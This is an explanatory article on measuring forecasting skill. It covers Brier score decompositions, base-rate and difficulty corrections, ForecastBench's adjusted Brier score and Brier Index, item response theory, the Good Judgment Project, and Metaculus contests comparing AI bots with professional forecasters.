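The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest that "miscalibration" would be a better name. Resolution is larger when events happen much more often in some groups than in others. Uncertainty is the score for always stating the overall base rate. The skill score against that base rate is therefore resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty.

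If we read Finley's forecasts as probabilities of 100% and 0%, reliability is 0.0186, resolution 0.0025 and uncertainty 0.0179. The Brier score is 0.0339 and the skill score is −90%. If Finley had said 28% instead of "tornado" and 0.9% instead of "no tornado", reliability would have been zero and the skill score 14%, the same figure Doolittle gave in 1885. Finley could distinguish dangerous days from safe ones, but the yes/no format made the warnings look far too confident.

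This skill score is flawed because resolution counts any difference between groups, however obvious. Suppose 1,000 questions ask whether a national leader will lose office this month, each with a true probability of 2%. A forecaster who says 2% every time scores 0.0196, the same as the base rate, and has a skill score of zero. If half of the questions are reworded to ask whether the leader will stay in office, the forecaster answers 98% to those and still scores 0.0196. But the pooled base rate is now 50%, and forecasting that every time scores 0.25. Resolution is 0.48², or 0.2304, and the skill score rises to 92%, although the forecaster knows nothing new.

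Merkle and Hartman describe a related problem in the geopolitical tournaments, where the questions range from share prices to disease counts. Unlike a base rate for rainy days, a base rate for "the first answer listed" is not meaningful across such varied questions, and it changes if the organisers list the answers in a different order.

Meteorologists had been making this mistake with real data. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrate it with an imaginary planet that has two islands, where forecasters can do no better than state each island's usual range of temperatures. They should therefore have no skill. But if one island is usually above zero degrees and the other usually below, pooling the data gives a 50% base rate for temperatures above zero. Forecasts that only reflect which island is warmer then appear skilful, and almost perfect if the islands differ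 enough.

Hamill and Juras then examined 25 winters of rainfall forecasts for the United States. They used the equitable threat score, which is Gilbert's 1884 formula under a newer name. With all locations pooled, the forecasts scored 0.415. When they divided the locations into six groups by how often it rained heavily enough to count, scored each group separately and averaged the results, the score fell to about 0.28. Gilbert's figure for Finley may be inflated in the same way, because it pools 18 districts and Finley would have earned some credit for knowing which of them usually had tornadoes.

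The remedy is to give each group of similar questions its own base rate. The two forecasters discussed earlier answered 100 hard questions and 400 near-certain ones. Both said 2% on the near-certain questions, and the unskilled forecaster said 50% on every hard one. About 58 of the 500 events should happen, so the pooled base rate is 11.6%. Forecasting 11.6% on every question would give a Brier score of 0.103.

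| Method | Unskilled | Skilled |
|---|---|---|
| One base rate of 11.6% | 36% | 54% |
| Base rates of 50% and 2%, errors averaged before dividing | 0% | 27% |
| Base rates of 50% and 2%, skill scores averaged | 0% | 7% |

With one base rate for both groups, the unskilled forecaster seems to have removed over a third of the error. Using separate base rates correctly reduces this apparent improvement to zero. Hamill and Juras's two ways of combining the groups give different results for the skilled forecaster because averaging skill scores gives much more weight to the near-certain questions. Reporting the groups separately is more informative, as it shows that the skilled forecaster removed 36% of the error on the hard questions and none on the others.

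Question writers can also avoid the problem by choosing thresholds that make the base rate the same everywhere. Hamill and Juras suggest asking whether the temperature will exceed each island's own median. ForecastBench's question about whether the Philippines would have more riots than its recent average is similar. Whichever method analysts choose, Hamill and Juras advise them to score the baseline as if it were a competitor and check that it shows no skill.

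### Choosing the reference class

Using separate base rates means deciding which questions belong together. For a prime minister facing a confidence vote, the relevant class might be all heads of government, those in parliamentary systems, or those who have faced such votes. A narrow class usually makes a stronger baseline, but it contains fewer past cases.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecaster appears to have any skill. In the VIEWS data, a baseline based on 20 years of worldwide figures had an error of 56.17, compared with 49.36 for one based on each country's own previous 12 months. A forecaster with an error of 52 would have a skill score of 7% against the worldwide baseline and −5% against the country baseline. In 2022, however, the worldwide baseline had the smaller error.

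Hamill and Juras warn that calculating base rates from the same outcomes being scored makes the baseline look too accurate, especially in small classes, and so understates the forecaster's skill. In the extreme case, where every question is its own class, the base rate is the answer itself and nobody can beat it. Analysts should choose the classes before they see the results and, where possible, take base rates from earlier data.

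### Tiny baseline errors

Small errors lower a skill score sharply when events are rare, because the baseline's error is very small. A forecaster who says 5% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.0016 to an expected Brier score of 0.0099, which gives a skill score of −16%. The same four-point error on events with a 20% chance gives −1%. Hamill and Juras observed that modest errors can produce negative skill in places where heavy rain is rare.

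Skill scores also become unstable. Suppose 100 events each have a 1% chance, the baseline says 1% and a forecaster says 2%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, which gives the forecaster a skill score of −300%. If one event happens, which is about equally likely, the skill score is −1%. If two happen, it is slightly positive. One surprise in a group this small can also dominate an average of skill scores across groups. The difference between the forecaster's Brier score and the baseline's is much steadier, so analysts should report it next to the skill score. In this example, the two Brier scores differ by at most 0.0003 whether none, one or two of the events happen.

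## How can scores be corrected for question difficulty?

Scores vary much more between questions than between forecasters. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) ran 12 versions of AI forecasting systems on 400 ForecastBench questions, five times each. The choice of question accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and the choice of system for under 3%. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) reports shares of 85% and 0.5% in a comparison of seven models.

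Using a separate base rate for each kind of question removes some of this variation, but many one-off questions have no obvious reference class. Most difficulty corrections rely instead on how other forecasters did on the same question.

### Subtracting the crowd's score

The simplest correction subtracts the crowd's Brier score on a question from the forecaster's. Good Judgment Open calls the result a relative Brier score, and a negative value means the forecaster did better than the crowd. If a forecaster says 10%, the crowd says 30% and the event doesn't happen, the relative score is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. The subtraction also cancels bad luck that everyone shares. If every forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, each has a Brier score of 0.64 but a relative score of 0.

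A forecast has to be compared with the crowd's forecast from the same time. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the crowd's median at that moment, so someone who joins on the last day gets no credit for news that the crowd has also seen.

Metaculus's peer score does much the same with logarithms. Kevin Murphy gives the formula as

peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln g)

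where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities that everyone else gave to it. If one person says 80% and two others say 50% and 40%, the first person's peer score is +58 if the event happens and −101 if it doesn't.

Relative scores depend heavily on who else is answering. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 80% and has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Experts who say 75% have an expected score of 0.1625, so the perfect forecaster's advantage over them is only 0.0025. A mediocre forecaster who says 65% has an expected score of 0.1825, but novices who say 50% score 0.25. The mediocre forecaster's advantage over the novices is therefore 0.0675, which is 27 times the perfect forecaster's advantage over the experts.

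Subtracting a difficulty estimate from each score can change the ranking only when forecasters have answered different questions. If they all answered the same ones, the subtraction changes everyone's average by the same amount. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves this for market prices and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench.

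Some researchers also allow for how widely the scores on a question vary, by subtracting the question's average Brier score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) does this with data from Good Judgment Open, where users choose which questions to answer. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), which reports on an IARPA competition to combine human judgment with machine models, standardises the scores separately for each question on each day. People who joined a question late received the median score for the days they missed.

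Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in score on near-certain questions. Suppose an event has a 3% chance, nine forecasters say 1% and a tenth correctly says 3%. If the event doesn't happen, the nine score 0.0001 and the tenth scores 0.0009. This difference is trivial, but it makes the tenth forecaster's score three standard deviations worse than average. Someone who said 80% when nine others said 50% would get the same penalty if the event didn't happen.

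If the 3% event happens, the tenth forecaster finishes three standard deviations ahead, but that is unlikely. The only person with the right probability therefore finishes about 2.8 standard deviations behind on average. Plain subtraction doesn't have this flaw, because the tenth forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0004 better than the others', which makes the expected relative score slightly better too.

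### Estimating skill and difficulty together

Subtracting the crowd's score works badly if different people make up the crowd on different questions. A two-way fixed-effects model deals with this by estimating every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty at the same time. It assumes that

score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

which means that a harder question adds the same amount to everybody's score. The table shows a tiny example with two forecasters and three questions.

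| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.04 | – | 0.025 |
| B | – | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.090 |

B did better than A by 0.02 on Q2, the only question that both answered, although A is far ahead on the raw averages. The model fits all four scores exactly if A's effect is +0.01, B's is −0.01, and the question effects are 0, 0.03 and 0.17. In this fit, B is ahead by 0.02 and Q3 is a hard question.

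Q1 and Q3 do not affect this result because only one person answered each, so a change in the question effect can account for any score. B would still be ahead by 0.02 if B had scored 0.90 on Q3.

The ranking depends entirely on how Q2 turned out. If the event didn't happen, A would score 0.04 for saying 20%, and B would score 0.02 for saying 14%. If it had happened, A would have scored 0.64 and B 0.74, and the model would have ranked A ahead by 0.10.

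With more data, no set of effects fits every score exactly, so the analyst looks for the set with the smallest sum of squared errors. In a method Kevin Murphy describes, the analyst first treats all forecasters as equal and takes the average score on each question as its difficulty. The analyst then subtracts these difficulties from the scores and averages the remainders for each forecaster to estimate that forecaster's effect. Next, the analyst recalculates the difficulties after subtracting the forecasters' effects from the original scores, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Only the differences between forecasters' effects are meaningful, because adding 0.01 to every forecaster's effect and subtracting it from every question's leaves the fit unchanged.

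The model can compare forecasters who share no questions, as long as other forecasters with overlapping questions link them. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024. ForecastBench had to compare them through models that came in between. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that such comparisons are extrapolated rather than head-to-head, although it calls the adjustment a serious attempt to bridge the gap.

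Each link adds uncertainty. In the earlier example with 100 hard questions, the difference between two forecasters had a standard error of 0.024. A chain of four independent links, each with that standard error, has a standard error of 0.048.

The forecasters who link rounds also need to stay equally good. If a linking system gets a better search tool between two rounds and improves by 0.02, the fixed-effects model will estimate that the second round's questions were easier, and everyone who answered only those will look 0.02 worse. A linking system whose knowledge becomes outdated has the opposite effect. ForecastBench stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark.

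### ForecastBench's formula

ForecastBench uses fixed effects for its dataset questions, which it generates from data series. For its market questions, which come from prediction platforms, its main leaderboard uses the squared error of the market price as the measure of difficulty. If the price was 90% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.01. The difficulty-adjusted Brier score on question i is then

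(f − o)² − γᵢ + γ̄

where γᵢ is the question's difficulty and γ̄ is the average difficulty of the whole reference set. Adding γ̄ makes no difference to the ranking. It returns the scores to a familiar range, so someone who says 50% on every question in the reference set still gets 0.25.

Anyone who submits the market price scores exactly γ̄, however easy the questions are. Dominus points out that copying does slightly worse in practice, because the price ForecastBench shows forecasters is ten days older than the one in the formula.

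The earlier example of 100 hard questions and 400 near-certain ones shows how much the formula corrects for difficulty. If the market is as well informed as the skilled forecaster, γ̄ is 0.048. The unskilled forecaster still says 50% on every hard question and the correct 2% on every near-certain one.

| Forecaster | Questions answered | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Hard only | 0.160 | 0.048 |
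| Skilled | All 500 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Unskilled | Near-certain only | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| Unskilled | All 500 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Unskilled | Hard only | 0.250 | 0.138 |

The adjustment removes the lead that the unskilled forecaster gains by answering only near-certain questions, but it leaves the two forecasters tied. The unskilled forecaster's adjusted score also varies from 0.048 to 0.138 depending on the questions. The formula would work perfectly if the gap between a forecaster's score and the market's were the same on every question, but the unskilled forecaster matches the market on easy questions and is 0.09 worse on hard ones.

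The same problem can put good forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose one forecaster beats a weaker market by 0.09 on hard questions and another beats it by 0.05, while both only match it on near-certain ones. If the first answers all 500 questions and the second answers only the 100 hard ones, their average advantages are 0.018 and 0.05, so the worse forecaster ranks first. Real forecasters' advantages do vary with difficulty. Dominus estimates that when the market's Brier score rises on ForecastBench, the average forecaster's rises only about two thirds as much.

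A market price is also a poor measure of difficulty if hardly anyone is trading. The price might be 50% for an event that has a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows only the base rate would beat that market by about 0.20 on average. This is more than twice the skilled forecaster's advantage over a guess on the hard questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters. Because researchers set the skill of each simulated forecaster, they can check whether a scoring method ranks them correctly. According to Dominus's account of the institute's technical report, the adjusted Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.81 for the peer score, 0.78 for a Brier skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

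In some of the simulations, the market's difficulty matched how hard forecasters found the questions less closely than usual. The results are good evidence that adjusting for difficulty works better than using raw scores when question sets differ. They are weaker evidence about how well the adjustment works in a real tournament, because real forecasters' advantages may not vary with difficulty as the simulated ones do.

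### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted its adjusted scores to a scale called the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A perfect record has an index of 100%, always saying 50% gets 50%, and being certain of the wrong answer every time gets 0%. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70%, the same as for someone who said 70% for every event that happened and 30% for every event that didn't. An index of 70% doesn't mean the forecaster was right 70% of the time. Someone who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that didn't would be on the right side every time but have an index of only 51%.

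The conversion does nothing about difficulty. The unskilled forecaster's raw score of 0.066 on all 500 questions becomes a respectable-looking 74%. That is why ForecastBench applies the difficulty adjustment first. (An adjusted score can in principle be negative, and so have no real square root. ForecastBench would count a negative average as zero, but Kevin Murphy notes that none of the leading systems has needed this.)

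The adjusted index can also change when a forecaster's record doesn't. If the reference set gets harder, γ̄ rises and everyone's index falls. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although they made no new forecasts and their margin over the market stayed the same. An index from April therefore can't be compared directly with one from August.

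A score is strictly proper if only an honest forecast maximises its expected value. The Brier Index is not strictly proper, although Kučinskas and colleagues originally wrote that it was. They published a correction on 5 March 2026 after readers pointed out the error. With a single question, the index is 100% minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who honestly says 70% expects an index of 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%, while one who says 100% expects 70%.

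The square root makes this gamble attractive because it shrinks large penalties more than small ones. The benefit of exaggerating fades as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier score settles near its expected value. For ten independent events that each have a 70% chance, a forecast of about 72% maximises the expected index. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, so the incentive to exaggerate is tiny unless many of the outcomes depend on each other.

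The error had no effect on ForecastBench's rankings, because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before it takes the square root. Taking the square root first can change the ranking. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.01 on market questions and 0.16 on dataset questions, while another scores 0.04 and 0.1225. The second forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.081 against 0.085. But converting the scores before averaging gives the first forecaster 90% and 60%, for an average of 75%, and the second 80% and 65%, for an average of 72.5%. Kevin Murphy averages the indexes this way and warns that the ranking may differ.

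### Item response theory

Schools face a similar problem when students sit different exams, and item response theory is the standard way to put their results on one scale. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. The remaining number, a, is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

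With a = 1 and b = 0, raising a person's ability from 0 to 1 increases their chance of success from 50% to 73%. On a very easy question, with b = −4, the same improvement raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A correct answer to the easy question is therefore weak evidence of who is better, and the model gives it little weight. This is an advantage over fixed effects, under which a difference in skill produces the same difference in scores on every question.

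Item response theory (IRT) was designed for answers that are either right or wrong, so researchers had to adapt it to forecasts, which are probabilities. *An IRT forecasting model* connects IRT to proper scoring rules and estimates each forecaster's expertise together with each event's difficulty and discrimination, which is how well the event separates stronger forecasters from weaker ones.

In 2021, members of SAGE, one of the three research groups in IARPA's competition on human and machine forecasting, published a larger test. For the first season (2018), 1,939 volunteers spent about 50 minutes on questionnaires and tests covering intelligence, thinking style and knowledge. Only 559 of them made forecasts, and the researchers focused on the 326 who made at least five. Participants chose which of IARPA's 188 questions to answer and when, and they answered 14 on average. Earlier studies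 had avoided these gaps in the data by using only the most popular questions.

The SAGE researchers also had to allow for timing, because forecasts became steadily more accurate as deadlines approached. They tried an item response model and a simpler adjusted average, both of which accounted for when people made their forecasts. Both methods measured skill better than the plain averages that many earlier studies had used. When people had few resolved forecasts, the tests they took at the start helped predict their later accuracy, but past performance became the better predictor as results accumulated. The researchers also used the skill estimates to help decide how much weight to give each person in a combined forecast.

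Item response models need a lot of data because they estimate two numbers for every question. Their ability scale is also relative to the group being scored. Researchers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so someone who scores 1 among novices may be worse than someone who scores 0 among superforecasters.

The standard model gives each person a single ability, which can hide important differences. If one forecaster is excellent on elections and poor on wars, and another is the reverse, they may get the same θ after answering 50 questions of each kind, which doesn't help someone decide whom to ask about a war. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses an extended version that places language models and questions on a map. After allowing for overall ability and question difficulty, a language model is more likely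 to correctly answer the questions closest to it. But a question can be placed on the map only after some language models have answered it.

Prophet Arena, a live test of AI forecasters introduced in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), uses market prices to judge how hard its questions are. According to Vaticinus Research, it also uses an item response model to give less weight to questions that hardly separate the forecasters. This weighting reduces the effect of padding with easy questions, but it may also discount a question on which one forecaster knew something that everyone else missed.

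### The score a forecaster expected

Scores can be corrected for difficulty without data from other forecasters. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes comparing a forecaster's Brier score with the score they should expect if they believe their own forecasts, which is f(1 − f) for a forecast of f. An oracle that answers only easy questions with forecasts of 2% should expect a score of about 0.02, so a score of 0.02 is unremarkable.

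Comparing a forecaster's actual Brier score with the score their own probabilities imply is good at catching overconfidence. A forecaster who says 5% about events with a 20% chance should expect a score of 0.0475 if they trust their forecasts, but will average about 0.18. However, someone who says 50% every time expects 0.25 and always gets exactly that, even if they know nothing about the questions.

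If the forecast is f and the true probability is p, the actual score exceeds the expected one by (p − f)(1 − 2f) on average, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose half of the events in a set have a 10% chance and half have a 30% chance. Someone who forecasts 20% every time will match their expected score in the long run, and so will someone who correctly forecasts 10% or 30% for each event. The method therefore checks calibration and needs to be used alongside a measure of skill.

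### Reporting results by probability band

Scoring near-certain and uncertain questions separately also helps when forecasters have answered different mixtures of the two. If analysts counted questions as uncertain when the market price was between 5% and 95%, the forecaster who beat the market by 0.09 on uncertain questions would rank above the one who beat it by 0.05, and the two would tie on the near-certain questions.

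*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) averages the forecasts of several AI systems and sorts the questions into easy, medium and hard by how uncertain that average is. Within each group, it reports the raw Brier score and a version with each question's average score subtracted. Using both corrections is more informative than using either alone, but the groups depend on the systems' own forecasts, so a question they are all wrongly confident about will count as easy.

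Analysts must not use the outcomes to choose the difficulty bands. Of 400 events that each have a 2% chance, about eight will happen. If an analyst moves those eight into the hard band because most people scored badly on them, a forecaster who said 20% for all 400 will score 0.64 in that band, better than the 0.96 of a forecaster who correctly said 2%.

Even choosing questions by their true probability can be unfair, as Lee and colleagues show for their simulated worlds. Suppose 900 events have a 2% chance and 100 have an 80% chance, but forecasters have no information that distinguishes the two groups. The best forecast for every event is then 9.8%. If the organisers pick 100 of each kind to make a balanced test, 41% of the chosen events should happen, and forecasting 9.8% for each would give an expected Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

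Selecting questions by information the forecasters also have, such as how far ahead they must predict, doesn't cause this problem. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, weighting the results to undo the selection hardly changed the ranking of models, so the problem isn't always large.

Narrow bands also contain fewer questions. If a band contains only 25 hard questions like those in the earlier example, the standard error of the difference between the two forecasters is 0.048. Their true gap of 0.09 would usually be too small to distinguish from luck.

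### Kinds of question missing from the record

No correction can supply evidence about kinds of question that aren't in the record. If two forecasters gave identical answers to 500 questions about elections, share prices and sport, all of these methods would give them the same score. If one then put the chance of an AI disaster next year at 3% and the other put it at 0.03%, their earlier results wouldn't favour either number. An analyst could assume that skill on the old questions carries over to the new one, but the evidence for that assumption would have to come from outside the record.

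## What happens when people and machines answer the same questions?

When forecasters all answer the same questions, none of them can score better by picking easy ones. Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the people and AI systems compared on ForecastBench did not all answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore had to correct for difficulty before it could announce in July 2026 that people and AI were probably equally good at forecasting.

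Two long-running programmes have compared forecasters on the same questions. The Good Judgment Project compared people with each other from 2011 to 2015, and Metaculus has compared professional forecasters with bots since 2024.

### The Good Judgment Project

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that each season of the Good Judgment Project lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions.

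The organisers tried to keep out trivial questions by choosing ones with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%. If the true probabilities had been spread evenly over that range and hadn't changed while the questions were open, even a perfect forecaster would have expected a Brier score of about 0.197. But the best individual in the second year scored roughly 0.07, which is what a perfect forecaster would expect on events with an 8% chance. Luck and questions with several possible answers may explain part of the difference, and the organisers may have thought some questions more uncertain than they were. Still, many questions probably became much easier while they were open, which careful selection at the start couldn't prevent.

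Easy days late in a question's life improve everyone's average, so a raw score from the project is a poor measure of skill. Researchers who use its data usually standardise the scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein compare each person with others in the same experimental group, so a question that everybody found easy gives nobody an advantage.

Each season, the project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters, ranking them by Brier score, or by earnings if they traded on its prediction markets. Among several thousand people, the top 2% will always include some with impressive records, even if everyone is guessing. Their performance on new questions the next year is a better test of skill.

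### How much of the superforecasters' lead was luck?

About 70% of superforecasters finished in the top 2% again, compared with the about 2% expected if the rankings had been pure luck. That rules out luck as the main explanation, but the 70% figure may not measure skill alone.

People at the top of a ranking are usually both skilled and lucky. Their skill carries over to the next year but their luck doesn't, so on average they fall back towards the rest, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* gives a correlation of about 0.65 between individuals' results in one year and the next. If the results follow a bell curve, the top 2% would on average be 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the first year and about 1.6 above it in the next. But only about 27% of them would make the top 2% again. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have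 to be about 0.95.

The discrepancy probably arose because the project put the superforecasters in teams together, where they could share research and criticise each other's reasoning. Tetlock and Gardner report that the group's lead grew in the second and third years, when regression to the mean alone should have shrunk it. So perhaps a third of the original lead was luck, and better teams, and probably more effort, more than made up for it. A cleaner test would have left a random half of each year's top 2% in their old groups.

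The project established that some people are consistently better than others at forecasting events up to about a year ahead. Past accuracy identifies these people better than credentials do. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 measures from over 20 papers and listed them in five categories, roughly in order of how closely they track forecasting skill. Measures based on accuracy came first, and expertise, which includes education and professional experience, came last.

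This was evidence of skill relative to other volunteers, but beating them by a wide margin doesn't show that a superforecaster's probabilities are close to the truth on questions that everyone finds hard. The method also needs 100 or more questions that resolve within months, as Atanasov and Himmelstein point out, so it can't identify people who are good at forecasting decades ahead. Because the organisers avoided questions with probabilities below 10%, the tournaments provided few chances to tell someone who judges 1% risks well from someone who calls them all 3%.

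### How Metaculus matches professionals against bots

Metaculus launched its contests, now called FutureEval, in July 2024. The series began with more than 300 yes/no questions for bots, and Metaculus paid ten professional forecasters to answer 100 of them. It picks these professionals for their records on its site and their clear explanations of their forecasts. The contests now also include numerical and multiple-choice questions.

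According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, professional forecasters in the January to April 2026 season answered a random sample of each week's bot questions, subject to some scheduling constraints. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had an hour and a half at the end of those three days and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts or comments. Only the forecasts in place when a question closed were scored. This avoids a problem in the Good Judgment Project, where people were also scored on the days after the news had nearly settled a question.

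To discourage copying, Metaculus wanted questions for which nobody could look up a good probability elsewhere. That doesn't keep out near-certain questions, because a question can be new to every forecasting site and still have an obvious answer.

Some questions also test the same piece of knowledge repeatedly. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox before the end of the year. If the virus spread widely, many of the answers would be Yes, and if it didn't, most would be No. Metaculus therefore gave related questions less weight in that first contest. In a group of N logically related questions, each counts as

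log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

of a normal question. Three related questions count for half each, or 1.5 in total, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count for about six. The weights made a real difference. One bot rose from 13th to sixth in an interim ranking, partly because it had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. By spring 2026 Metaculus was giving all the professionals' questions full weight.

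The contest's main measure is the head-to-head score, a peer score with only two competitors. For a yes/no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals', so zero means the two did equally well. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

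Metaculus combines the forecasts of each team's members. For yes/no questions it takes the median, so one wild forecast has little effect. The human team has all ten professionals, and the bot team has the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals didn't answer. If Metaculus had chosen the bots using the questions both teams answered, it would have picked some that were just lucky on those questions, and their luck would have inflated the bot team's score.

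### Results since 2024

The table shows every season in which both teams competed. A negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' typical probability for the outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
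| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

Wilson and Bash report that the bots had 424 questions in early 2025 and the professionals answered 100 of them. The two groups had 93 scored questions in common in the next contest and 99 in the spring 2026 contest.

The bots showed no sign of catching up in the first year. The professionals won three of the four contests by margins that luck could not easily explain, and in the last of them a gap that large had about a 0.00001 probability of arising by chance. Metaculus concluded in 2025 that there was no clear trend, but most of the gap had gone by the following spring.

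Better models and better systems built around them were both part of the reason. In early 2025, a simple Metaculus bot that searched the news once and ran a single prompt several times won the bot tournament. The best bot of this kind came 14th out of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a successor, and nine used GPT-5.4.

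In the summer results, which Wilson published on 1 December 2026, the gap was 0.26 points (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 93% of the time. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the approximate interval in the table. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

### "No significant difference" and "equal"

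The high p-value for the summer result only means that the data are compatible with bots and professionals being equally good. They are also compatible with quite large differences in either direction. The summer interval runs from a clear win for the professionals by more than six points to a clear win for the bots. It is wider than the spring interval, so although the summer estimate of −0.26 is closer to zero than the spring estimate of −1.25, it is weaker evidence that the true gap is small. Pooling the two seasons gives an average of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1.

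To show that two teams are equal for practical purposes, an analyst has to decide how large a gap would matter and then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of five points, the spring result just passes and the summer result fails. With a margin of three, both fail. Estimating the gap to within one point either way would take roughly 1,300 questions like those in spring, or 13 seasons' worth, and the bots would have changed by then.

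Metaculus makes the same distinction in its spring report, warning readers not to confuse the result with a tie. But the two seasons do show that the gap is no longer as large as the 18 and 20 points of early 2025, both of which lie far outside the 2026 intervals.

The spring average also hides an odd pattern. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each side were equally likely to win any given question. They nearly lost anyway because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This can happen when one side is more confident. Suppose the professionals give an event 2% and the bots give it 5%. If it doesn't happen, the bots lose 3 points. If it does, they gain 92. A single surprise of this kind in 99 questions would raise the bots' average for the season by almost a point, which is most of the spring gap. (Some developers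 cap their bots' probabilities so as not to be on the wrong end of such a surprise.)

One confident error can badly distort a ranking, as a question from the first contest shows. The median bot gave a 62% chance that "Rockstar" would win a music award. One of Metaculus's own bots gave 1%, and lost 383 points when "Rockstar" won. That loss helps explain why the bot was 40th in the interim ranking of bots, although it was first by head-to-head score against the professionals, who hadn't answered that question.

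Results by type of question are even noisier. In spring 2026, the bots scored −2.51 on 63 yes/no questions and −5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on numerical ones. The overall near-tie therefore combines a small deficit on yes/no questions, which make up most track records, with a small lead on numerical ones, though the samples are too small to establish either.

Numerical questions also let bots gain points without forecasting better. If the answer has to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers and none in between. People can't easily do this because they have to draw their forecasts on a screen. When Metaculus found such questions, it converted them to a format that prevents this.

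### Were the shared questions too easy?

When both teams answer the same questions, neither can choose easier ones, but the whole set may still be easy. If both teams say 2% and the event doesn't happen, the head-to-head score is zero. A season full of such questions would produce a small gap between the teams, whatever their skill.

Metaculus reports that 67% of the yes/no questions in the spring bot tournament resolved No, close to the usual share on its site. The share of near-certain questions among the 99 is unknown, because it can't be worked out from that figure and the spring report doesn't break the questions down by uncertainty.

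The intervals imply that the standard deviation of scores on individual questions fell from about 42 points in April–June 2025 to only 18 in spring 2026, so the two teams had come to agree much more closely. The bots may have learned to forecast like professionals, or the later questions may have been easier. If the bots hadn't improved but the teams had tied on 84% of the spring questions because the answers were obvious, the standard deviation would have fallen to 18 and the expected score would have been about −3.2. That score is inside the spring interval, so the head-to-head scores alone can't rule out the possibility that the questions got easier and the bots didn't improve.

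Comparisons with weaker forecasters make this explanation unlikely. On the summer questions where the top ten bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08. The questions were hard enough to separate the full group of bots from the professionals, so they would probably also have revealed a gap of that size between the professionals and the best bots, if one existed. In spring, Metaculus tested eight models at standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight did better at the higher level. That test used all 297 scored questions, and the shared questions were roughly a random third of these.

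A smaller share of easy questions is quite possible and would matter less. If a quarter of the spring questions had been guaranteed ties, the gap on the rest would have been 1.7 points instead of 1.25. The uncertainty due to luck is several times larger than this difference.

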